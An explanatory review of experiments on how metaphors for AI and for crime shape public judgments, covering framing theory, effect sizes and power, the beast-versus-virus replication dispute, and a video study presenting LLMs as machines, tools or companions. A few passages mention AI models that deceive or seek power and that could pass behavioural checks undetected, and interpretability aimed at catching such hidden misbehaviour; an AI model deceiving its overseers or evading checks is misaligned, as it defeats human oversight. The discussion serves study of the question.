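# Experimental evidence on how metaphors for AI shape public and policymaker judgments

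## Metaphors, framing and how the experiments measure their effect

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, more familiar thing. Researchers, companies and journalists describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a machine, a tool, an agent, a companion or a mind. They describe the research that tries to explain AI systems as a microscope, an MRI scan or a biology of neural networks. (A neural network is the kind of program on which current AI runs: a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training on data, where older software had rules that somebody wrote down.)

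Most voters and legislators will never examine a neural network, so they rely on other people's descriptions. A news story might call the system a tool or an agent, and it might say that scientists "scanned" a model or that they ran statistics on its activity. This wording might affect how much readers trust the system or which laws they want, or it might have no effect. Only experiments can settle the question, and researchers were running them on other subjects well before chatbots.

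### What a metaphor brings with it

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the concept that a speaker describes the target, and the concept used to describe it the source. In "AI is a tool", AI is the target and tools are the source. Readers can apply what they know about the source to the target. They know, for example, that a hammer has a user, that the user is responsible for what it breaks, and that it does nothing when nobody holds it. A reader who takes "AI is a tool" seriously may therefore conclude that somebody controls the system, that this person is to blame when it does harm, and that it does nothing on its own. Such conclusions are the metaphor's entailments. Readers can draw them without anyone stating them, and they can be false. The last one, for example, is false of a program that works through someone's email overnight.

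The standard account comes from the linguist Lakoff and the philosopher Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*. Their example is "time is money". Because money is a limited resource, the metaphor makes time one too, and English speakers budget it and run out of it. Lakoff and Johnson add that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights". Calling an AI system a "tool", for instance, highlights the user but hides the unusual way such systems are made. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, with saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", which highlights how they are made but leaves out the user. Lakoff and Johnson consider such differences normal, since people need several inconsistent metaphors to grasp any abstract concept.

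They also made a stronger claim, that metaphors organise thought as well as speech, but the evidence for this is weaker. Critics object that much of the support comes from language itself, according to the encyclopedia's entry. In some early experiments, physical sensations seemed to influence judgments in line with common metaphors (people holding a warm cup judged others to be "warmer"), but several attempts to repeat such results failed. According to one rival theory, the "career of metaphor", people work through a new metaphor piece by piece, as an analogy, but treat a familiar one as a plain category label. If this is right, "AI microscope" and "black box" may affect readers differently, because "black box" has probably become an ordinary term for anything opaque.

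Framing is a broader concept than metaphor. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* quotes the definition that researchers usually cite, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A writer can do this without metaphor, for example by leading with jobs or with safety. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents the same facts in different ways, from emphasis framing, in which each version stresses different facts. In a famous experiment on equivalence framing, people were much more likely to favour a disease programme when its description gave the number of people certain to survive than when it gave the matching number certain to die.

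Metaphors for AI are a form of emphasis framing, which affects how worrying a result is. Someone whose preference changes when the same outcome is described in terms of "deaths" instead of "survivors" is being inconsistent, but someone who wants stricter rules for AI when it is called an "agent" instead of a "tool" may be responding sensibly to different information. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Psychology of Framing* whether framing effects in general threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response. An experiment can show that a metaphor changed people's judgments, but whether it misled them depends on whether what they inferred from it is true of AI.

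### Metaphors for AI and metaphors for looking inside it

The first group of metaphors describes AI itself as a machine, a tool, an agent, a companion or a mind. The second describes interpretability research, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations.

Interpretability research exists because developers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so even the developers cannot say in detail why a model gives the answer it does. Researchers record the network's internal activity while it processes a text and search for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, called features. They then trace how features affect one another in chains called circuits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard illustration, a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas.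 The researchers found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". To check that these features affected the answer, they suppressed them and activated features for California instead, and the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered "Sacramento".

All three "seeing inside" metaphors have first-hand sources from Anthropic in 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an effort to "build a kind of AI microscope". The technical paper by Lindsey and colleagues has biology in its title and opens with the comparison: "The challenges we face in understanding language models resemble those faced by biologists." In his essay, Amodei sets the goal of creating "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI", and later speaks of a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to deceive or to seek power.

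The first-hand texts contain many caveats. Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not yet. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then into only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Amodei's MRI was something he hoped for when he wrote, and he bet that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. Headlines omit these caveats. On the day Anthropic published, Fortune ran Kahn's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (2025), and IBM later published *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. In 2026 TechSpot, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported that some researchers treat language models less like software and more like living systems.

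Since Amodei wrote, the main work at two laboratories has moved further from building an MRI that would "fully reveal" a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

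The two families of metaphor also appear together, which makes them harder to test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later, so that researchers can read off a list of words the model has not written. "Lens" is a seeing-inside metaphor, but the same post also describes such a word as being on the model's mind, while stating that the results do not settle whether Claude is conscious. The press took up the mind metaphor, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the research paper. If people become more trusting or more worried after reading a text like this, either metaphor could equally be the cause.

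Thinking of an AI system as a partner in dialogue rather than a box to be opened shifts attention from its internals to how it behaves under questioning. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, writing for Warwick Business School, doubt that opening the box will be enough in practice, because what a network computes is spread across the whole of it. They would instead cross-examine the system and check its consistency over time, much as people come to trust one another without inspecting anyone's neurons. They concede that a deceptive system could pass such checks and that internal analysis still matters for safety.

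### How to read the experiments

Suppose researchers want to know whether calling AI an "agent" makes people more worried about it than calling it a "tool". They write two texts that differ only in that word, randomly assign each participant to read one, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment matters most because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text they read. In an ordinary survey, people who call AI a companion may well trust it more, but perhaps they call it a companion because they already trust it.

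An experiment that only compares two metaphors can't show which of them changed people's judgments. Steen and colleagues (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, made this criticism of well-known experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus, and asked for a control group that read about crime as a "problem". *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* argues in reply that no outside standard shows "problem" to be neutral. Neutral wording is even harder to find for AI, because the plain term already contains the word "intelligence". A control group is still worth having, but it is safer to treat its wording as one more framing than as a neutral baseline.

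In a between-person design, each participant sees one version. In a within-person design, the same people respond to both versions, or answer before and after seeing one, so each person serves as their own baseline. This requires far fewer participants, but people who see both versions can guess what the researchers are testing and adjust their answers.

Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. Without preregistration, readers cannot tell how many comparisons the researchers tried. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A study with 20 unrelated outcomes and no true effect on any of them therefore has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding.

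Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. To measure size, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers and call the result d. *How big a sample do I need?* explains that an average difference can't be interpreted without knowing how much people vary within each group. If worry about AI averages 4.3 in one group and 4.0 in the other on a seven-point scale, with a spread of 1.5, then d is 0.2. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* gives the usual labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8. If answers are bell-shaped, even a medium d of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a d of 0.1, the figure is 53%.

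Small effects take a great many people to detect. A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered a rule for this that fits on a fingernail:

n ≈ 16/d²

Here n is the number of people in each of two groups. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. The difference between the group averages varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of about √(2/n), measured in standard deviations of individual responses. To count as significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So d must equal 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which Lehr rounds up to 16/d².

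For d = 0.5, the rule gives 16/0.25, or 64 people per group. For d = 0.1, it gives 16/0.01, or 1,600. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. An experiment comparing five metaphors needs about 8,000 participants to detect differences of 0.1. The rule also works for percentages. Detecting a rise in support for a law from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 people per group. For within-person designs, Lehr replaces the 16 with 8 and uses the spread of people's individual changes. If people's two answers correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 32 people in all, compared with 128 in two separate groups.

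The same arithmetic shows why a non-significant (null) result seldom proves that a metaphor has no effect. Suppose two groups of 64 give identical averages. The 95% margin of error on d is about 0.35, so the true effect could still be larger than "small". With 1,600 per group the margin shrinks to 0.07, and researchers can fairly call any effect tiny. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, accordingly treats planning for power as deciding which effect sizes a study will be able to reject. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect. With 64 people per group, only an observed d above roughly 0.35 reaches significance, so if the true effect is 0.1, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least three times the true size.

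It also matters what the researchers measured. "People's view of AI" covers at least five different things:

| Outcome | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What people think is true of AI | "How far can this system form intentions?" (1 to 7) |
| Perceived understanding | How well people say they understand it | "How well do you understand how it reaches its answers?" |
| Trust | What people report feeling about it | "I would feel safe depending on this system." |
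| Reliance | Whether people act on its output | Participants keep or change their own answer after seeing the system's |
| Policy preference | Which rules people favour | "Should the law require tests before release?" |

Studies that measure perceived understanding also need to test understanding by asking people to explain or predict what the system does, because the two measures can differ. Trust and reliance can also differ. For example, a person may say they distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer.

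Policy preference is the hardest judgment to infer from the others. Amodei is confident that an "MRI for AI" is coming, but in the same essay he opposes, for now, any law requiring companies to perform one, because it is unclear what such a law should ask for. He wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability in their tests. A reader who shares his confidence could just as easily decide that the scan should be compulsory or that companies are already handling the matter and need no law.

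## Metaphor experiments on subjects other than AI

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy preference were about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) compared the preferences of people who had read that crime is a "beast" with those of people who had read that it is a "virus". They reported large differences, but another team found none, and the two sides disagreed about why. Similar experiments about AI would face the same difficulties.

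### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky first checked what each metaphor implies. They asked 28 people to imagine a real wild beast preying on a city, or a real virus infecting one, and to say what the city should do. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example by teaching residents better hygiene. If readers apply these conclusions to crime, those given the beast metaphor should favor police and prisons, and those given the virus metaphor should favor treating causes such as poverty and bad schools.

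In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other as a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote in their own words what Addison should do, and two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. Enforcement was proposed by 74% of the students who read the beast version and 56% of those who read the virus version.

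In an online version of the experiment, the reports differed by only one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging Addison. Enforcement was proposed by 71% of participants who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". Many of these participants had simply asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. The researchers had also asked everyone what a police officer's role in Addison was, and when they used those answers to reclassify the ambiguous replies, the gap widened to 59% against 37%.

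When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of participants in the student experiment and 7% in the one-word version named the metaphor. Most cited the crime statistics, which were the same for everybody. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that metaphors work covertly, but people might also cite statistics because they want to look rational. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) therefore asked participants to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____". Those who could not remember the word had been influenced as much as those who could. However, a reader can notice a word while reading and forget it a minute later, so these results show that people do not report the metaphor's influence, but not that they never noticed the metaphor.

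Three more experiments in the 2011 paper narrow down how the effect might come about. In one, participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with neither word in it. The two groups proposed enforcement at nearly the same rate (64% and 65%), so having the word in mind was not enough to change their proposals. In another, participants chose which of four aspects of Addison to investigate further, and 40% of the beast readers picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus readers. In the third, the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, and this difference disappeared. They argue that an early metaphor affects how people read everything after it. For example, "defense systems have weakened" has a different meaning in a story about a predator than in one about an infection.

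Thibodeau and Boroditsky also compared the effect of the metaphors with differences between political parties. The metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the online experiments, while Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8. Later data did not support the paper's boldest claim, that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party affiliation.

### The failed repetition

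Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers objected to more than the missing control group. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* they pointed out that the "one-word" report was full of other metaphors. Addison had been "in good shape", had "succumbed" to crime and needed to "regain its strength", and readers could attach all of this to either a beast or a virus. Nor had anyone measured what participants wanted before they read the report. The team wrote six versions, in which crime was a beast, a virus or a "problem", each with and without the supporting metaphors. (In the plainer text, for instance, Addison had been "secure" instead of "in good shape".)

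The researchers ran four experiments. The first tested 253 Dutch speakers with a text about Almere, a real Dutch city. The second tested 259 Americans with a text about Addison. The third dropped the question about participants' prior preferences, in case answering it had fixed their opinions. The first three experiments each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement policies.

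Neither the metaphor nor the supporting metaphors made a significant difference in any of the four experiments. In the American experiment that also asked people beforehand, average support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 out of 2 after they read about Addison, whichever version they saw. Steen and colleagues think that reading about crime makes people want enforcement. But the question had also changed, from one about the country's ten largest cities to one about a single city in the middle of a crime wave.

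Converting both teams' percentages to an effect size shows how far apart they really are. With a two-way outcome, the spread of individual answers is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of all participants who chose enforcement. In the original one-word experiment, 80 of 113 beast readers (70.8%) and 72 of 133 virus readers (54.1%) did so. Overall that is 62%, which gives a spread of √(0.62 × 0.38), or about 0.49, and

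d = (0.708 − 0.541) / 0.49 ≈ 0.34

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/113 + 1/133), or 0.25, so the true effect could be anything from 0.09 to 0.59.

In the large follow-up, with both texts combined, 189 of 358 beast readers (53%) and 187 of 339 virus readers (55%) ranked an enforcement policy first, as did 56% of those who read about a "problem". The same calculation gives a d of −0.05, with a range from −0.20 to 0.10. This range overlaps the earlier one only at about 0.1. If both experiments measured the same thing, that is the most plausible size of the effect, and neither experiment had close to the 1,600 people per group needed to detect it reliably. But they may not have, since people wrote their own proposals in one experiment and ranked a list in the other.

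### The reply and what was left of the effect

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky traced the disagreement to one of the five policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". Both teams had counted it as enforcement because 35 people in an earlier survey rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). When 242 people rated it in 2014, the average was 37, while the ratings of the other four policies had hardly changed. The public's preferences had also shifted since the earlier experiments, with fewer participants choosing economic programmes (21%, down from 32%) or longer prison sentences (7%, down from 14%) and more choosing neighbourhood watches (26%, up from 16%). Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest several possible reasons, including the end of the worst of the economic crisis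 and the news about race and policing in 2013 and 2014.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined 350 participants from the large follow-up with 526 new ones. Under the old sorting of answers, readers of the virus metaphor leaned more towards enforcement than readers of the beast metaphor, the opposite of the prediction. With neighbourhood watches counted as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. The researchers concluded that the original effect was still there.

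The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The difference between 34.0% and 29.6% is not statistically significant in a plain comparison (chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time). The significant result in the reply comes from a regression model that used automatically selected predictors and let the metaphor's effect differ between men and women. Virus readers were clearly more likely than beast readers to choose neighbourhood watches (32% against 20%). But they were less likely to choose economic programmes (18% against 24%), which is the opposite of what the conclusion predicts. So the word did change people's choices, but whether it moved them from enforcement to reform depends on how one classifies neighbourhood watches, which are an ambiguous case.

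To address this problem, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment without the ambiguous policy. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53% of those who read the virus metaphor. They tested whether the share of answers matching the metaphor differed from 50%, and the result was statistically significant. A direct comparison of the two groups narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, since chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

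*Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, a later paper from the same laboratory by Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare, reports a larger experiment that included crime among ten issues. When the researchers changed only the description of the problem, they found a 7-point gap between people who read about crime as a beast and people who read about it as a virus. Roughly 110 people read each version, so that figure is very imprecise by itself, but it is close to the 8 points in the two-policy experiment.

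The table shows the share of each group that favoured enforcement. A positive d means that the result went in the predicted direction.

| Experiment | What participants did | Beast | Virus | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, several metaphorical phrases | Wrote a proposal | 74% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, one word | Wrote a proposal | 71% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, one word | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% | 0.38 |
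| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, word in last sentence | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% | −0.11 |
| Steen and colleagues, large experiment | Ranked five policies | 53% | 55% | −0.05 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, combined data, re-sorted | Ranked five policies | 34% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, new experiment | Chose between two policies | 61% | 53% | 0.15 |
| Thibodeau and colleagues, crime only | Chose between two policies | 48% | 41% | 0.14 |

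The later estimates that show an effect of the metaphor are less than half the size of the early ones. This may be partly because a metaphor helps people think of a proposal but matters less once they can see all the options. However, the participants who chose what to investigate also chose from a list, and they showed the largest gap of all. Chance probably inflated some of the early results, as it tends to in small experiments that reach significance. By 2015 party politics made more difference than the metaphor, the reverse of the earlier result. The metaphor shifted responses by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more inclined to enforcement than other participants.

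The dispute also produced data on control groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 248 people to rate how severe each opening sentence made crime seem, out of 100. "Problem" scored 58, far below "virus" (78) and "beast" (80). "Horrific problem" scored 81, similar to the metaphors in severity, but people found it much more ordinary than either.

### Averages across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are a better guide to the general effects of metaphors than experiments on crime alone. Sopory and Dillard, in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), compared metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of 0.07 (a d of about 0.14) between reading the metaphor and changing one's attitude in its direction. Van Stee (2018) pooled studies from 2001 to 2015 and found a similar correlation of 0.09.

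The most detailed evidence on politics comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Compared with non-metaphorical versions, metaphors had an average effect of d = 0.11, roughly enough to raise support for a policy from 50% to 55%. The analysis excluded studies without a non-metaphorical version, including the original beast and virus experiments. The gap between two metaphors that push people in opposite directions could be about twice as large.

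The average effect differed greatly between two kinds of study. In 55 studies, the researchers put metaphorical expressions into the text, for example by describing the euro crisis with "casualties" and "under fire". The average effect in these was 0.04, or about two percentage points. In the other 36, the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, with or without metaphorical words. For instance, news stories can treat an election as a contest by reporting who is ahead and what tactics the candidates are using. The average effect in these studies was 0.22.

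These 36 studies do not establish that metaphors are powerful when writers build a whole message around them. A story about campaign tactics contains different facts from a story about the candidates' policies, and those facts could explain the effect without the metaphor. Brugman and colleagues also decided whether such a frame was metaphorical by looking up its name in a dictionary, so most readers would not consider some of these studies to be about metaphor. The figure of 0.04 better estimates the effect of changing the wording while keeping the information the same.

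The effect also depended on what the researchers measured. Across all 91 studies, it averaged 0.29 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, and 0.10 on attitudes, which include policy preferences. The gap was wider in the studies that changed only the wording, at 0.27 for beliefs and 0.03 for attitudes. Few studies measured intentions to act, and those showed no clear effect.

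Even these small averages may be somewhat too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies without a significant result often stay unpublished. Effects averaged 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and books, although that difference could be due to chance. However, experiments may understate the effect of metaphors in real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, reports that the metaphors scholars study in actual political language are typically more negative and more extreme than the ones experimenters test.

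### When a metaphor changes judgments

Some metaphors can have a real effect on some judgments even when the average effect is close to zero. For example, the war on cancer casts the disease as an enemy to attack, but much of cancer prevention consists of restraint, such as smoking less or eating less red meat. Hauser and Schwarz (2015) found, in the words of their title, that war metaphors for cancer "hurt (some) prevention intentions". Thibodeau and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the war metaphor makes an excellent slogan and may help with fund-raising, but seems to play down ordinary changes in behaviour. A study that measured only how seriously people take cancer would miss this. Experiments therefore need to measure the particular judgment that follows from the metaphor. The larger average effect on beliefs is consistent with this, since a belief about who is to blame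 is usually closer to what a metaphor implies than a vote on a policy is.

Readers also have to agree on what the metaphor's source implies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that one politician called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked them to guess which of four policies each would support. Enforcement was the guess of 87% for the politician who said "beast" and 40% for the one who said "virus". The 40% is not surprising, because people also talk about fighting viruses. If half of readers take a metaphor one way and half the other, it can affect all of them without changing the average.

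The experiment with ten issues somewhat supports this idea. When the policies repeated the metaphor, so that participants could "treat" the crime problem with better education or "attack" it with more patrols, 54.9% of choices matched the metaphor in the description. Without the repetition, 51.3% did, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. When the repeated wording clearly belonged to only one of the two metaphors, the figure was 58.9%, which is equivalent to a gap of about 18 percentage points between the two groups.

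To check whether people were just picking the option whose wording echoed the text, the researchers also swapped the verbs, so that participants could "attack" crime with education. If only the wording mattered, the matching share should have dropped well below 50%, but it was 50.1%. Both the wording and the underlying idea seem to matter, though Thibodeau and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate them. Not all the data favour repetition. Sopory and Dillard found the strongest persuasion, a correlation of 0.42, when a message used a single new metaphor for a familiar subject, introduced it early and did not extend it. The advantage of introducing it early is consistent with the crime experiments, where the metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence.

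Sopory and Dillard's finding that metaphors persuade more when the subject is familiar is harder to explain. Readers may need to know a subject fairly well before they can work out how a metaphor applies to it. Brugman and colleagues also found that messages built around a metaphorical idea had, on average, about half as much effect when the topic was science or education (0.11) as when it was something else (0.23). These averages do not support the proposal by Steen and colleagues that a metaphor matters only when readers need it to understand what a text is about. Steen and colleagues had suggested that most of their participants understood crime well enough without one.

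A settled opinion may matter more than familiarity. In the 2011 experiments, Republicans, who already leaned towards enforcement, chose in line with the metaphor 49% of the time, no better than chance, while Democrats and independents did so 63% of the time. In the follow-up, people's preferences before they read about Addison strongly predicted their preferences afterwards. People who know a good deal about a subject but have no firm view on what the government should do about it would then be the easiest to sway with a word. None of these experiments varied familiarity and prior opinion separately, so this remains a guess. Steen and colleagues recommended running the test again on a different topic.

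## Experiments that present AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

Many people are still making up their minds about chatbots, so descriptions might affect their views of chatbots more than their views of crime. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent to the experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus. Participants in the United States watched a short video that presented large language models (LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products) as machines, tools or companions, and then answered questions about what mental capacities LLMs have.

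### Three videos and forty capacities

The researchers drew on messages already in circulation and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" for explaining what a complex system does. The physical stance explains the system's behavior by its physical causes, the design stance by what the system is for, and the intentional stance by treating the system as an agent with beliefs and aims. If a chess program moves its queen out of danger, for example, one can explain the move by the currents in the computer's chips, by the fact that programmers built the program to find strong moves, or by supposing that it wants to keep its queen.

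Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, with much the same introduction and passage on training data. The machine video, based on the physical stance, explained that an LLM repeatedly predicts the next word and adds it to the text. A mechanism called attention draws information from the earlier words, and the LLM then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and selects one of the most likely. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the", for instance, it might select "beach" or "mountains". The tool video, based on the design stance, covered uses such as summarising text or practising for an interview, and gave tips on writing requests. In the companion video, based on the intentional stance, the narrator compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend, said it had empathy and compassion, and concluded that LLMs are "social and intelligent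 beings".

The videos therefore differed in much more than a metaphor. Only viewers of the tool video got advice on obtaining better answers. The companion video showed the LLM as a robot figure, while the other two showed it as a labelled box. Even the closing lines differed, with the narrator mentioning "reliable information" in the tool video and "when we can trust them" in the companion video. These are whole messages built around an idea, like those for which Brugman and colleagues found the larger average effects. Any difference between the groups could come from the facts, the pictures or the metaphor. (Hou and colleagues, who changed only the wording, got a null result.)

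After the video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The researchers then sorted the capacities into three groups whose ratings tended to rise and fall together, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. These labels are loose, as the "emotional" group, for example, included having free will and holding beliefs.

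### What viewers believed

The first study took place in November 2024 with 470 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None had special knowledge of computing. Those who watched the companion video gave the 40 capacities an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups (machine, tool and no video). The companion group gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while every group rated physiological capacities at about 1.1. So most companion viewers still doubted that LLMs have feelings or free will, though slightly less than the other groups did.

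Some viewers of the companion video may have just repeated what the narrator had told them. To check this, the researchers removed the five capacities that the video mentioned, and the difference remained. Viewers apparently drew further conclusions from the idea of a companion, as expected if metaphors have entailments. They may also have guessed that the researchers wanted high ratings.

Chen and colleagues also asked how human-like LLMs are, how far participants trusted their output, and how participants felt about them and about using them. The paper gives averages with margins of error, from which one can estimate effect sizes. For example, trust among the 116 people in the tool group averaged 4.77, with a margin of about 0.215 either way, so the standard deviation was about 0.215 / 1.96 × √116, or 1.18. Dividing the gap of 0.46 between the tool and companion groups by this standard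 deviation gives a d of 0.39.

| Outcome (1 to 7) | Groups compared | Averages | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities | Companion and the other three groups | 2.76 and 2.40 | 0.4 |
| Human-likeness | Companion and the other three groups | 2.62 and 2.15 | 0.4 |
| Trust in LLM output | Tool and companion | 4.77 and 4.31 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in getting LLMs to do what one wants | Tool and no video | 5.39 and 4.70 | 0.6 |
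| Confidence in getting LLMs to do what one wants | Machine and no video | 5.15 and 4.70 | 0.4 |
| Overall feelings about LLMs | Machine and no video | 4.98 and 4.48 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in one's own ratings of the capacities | Any video and no video | 4.95 and 4.47 | 0.4 |

Most of these effects are between small and medium. By Lehr's rule, a comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.37, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The evidence is weakest for overall feelings. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large among the four groups about 3% of the time, and this was one of five secondary questions.

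The companion group attributed the most mental capacity to LLMs but trusted their output least, while the tool group trusted it most. People may expect reliability from a tool but other qualities from a friend. However, the tool video also gave practical advice and ended on reliable information, which could have raised trust regardless of the metaphor.

Watching a video also made people more confident in their ratings, on average, even though different videos led them to different ratings. They cannot all have become better informed about the same question, so someone who feels surer about AI after an explanation may have learned something or may only have formed an opinion.

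### What an explanation of the mechanism changed

Of the three videos, the machine video is the closest to a message about interpretability, because it explains an LLM's behaviour by what happens inside it. This explanation hardly made LLMs seem less like minds. The published averages imply that the machine and tool groups together rated the 40 capacities at about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for people who watched no video. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall.

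The machine video made viewers more positive about LLMs than people who watched no video, and more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted, even though it contained no advice on how to use one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether viewers had understood next-word prediction or had become any better at using an LLM, so it is unclear whether this confidence was justified. The video had no clear effect on trust, which was between the levels in the tool and companion groups.

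A real message about interpretability would differ from this video. The narrator explained how LLMs work in general, without suggesting that anyone had looked inside a particular model, found something there or made it safer. Amodei's essay goes much further by describing a scan that finds dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's reports also describe models in terms of both mechanisms and thoughts, a combination of the machine and companion messages that Chen and colleagues did not test.

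### Whether viewers relied on the answers

In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people and added a task in which participants answered eight hard factual questions. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, and appeared with a response from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were correct and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One response, for example, stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's.

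The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacity to AI, but it did not make them rely more on Theta. Participants agreed with Theta 76% of the time in the group without a video, 75% in the machine group, 74% in the tool group and 77% in the companion group. Each group gave about 1,200 answers, so by a rough calculation a true difference of much more than five percentage points is unlikely.

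Whether a response contradicted itself affected agreement far more than which video participants watched. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. The drop was larger in the machine group, from 87% to 57%, while the other three groups averaged about 64% on contradictory responses. Learning how an LLM produces text may have made people more alert to contradictions. However, half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them shows caution but not necessarily better judgment. The researchers had preregistered this analysis, but the gap between 57% and 64% is modest, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone recommends machine videos as a safeguard.

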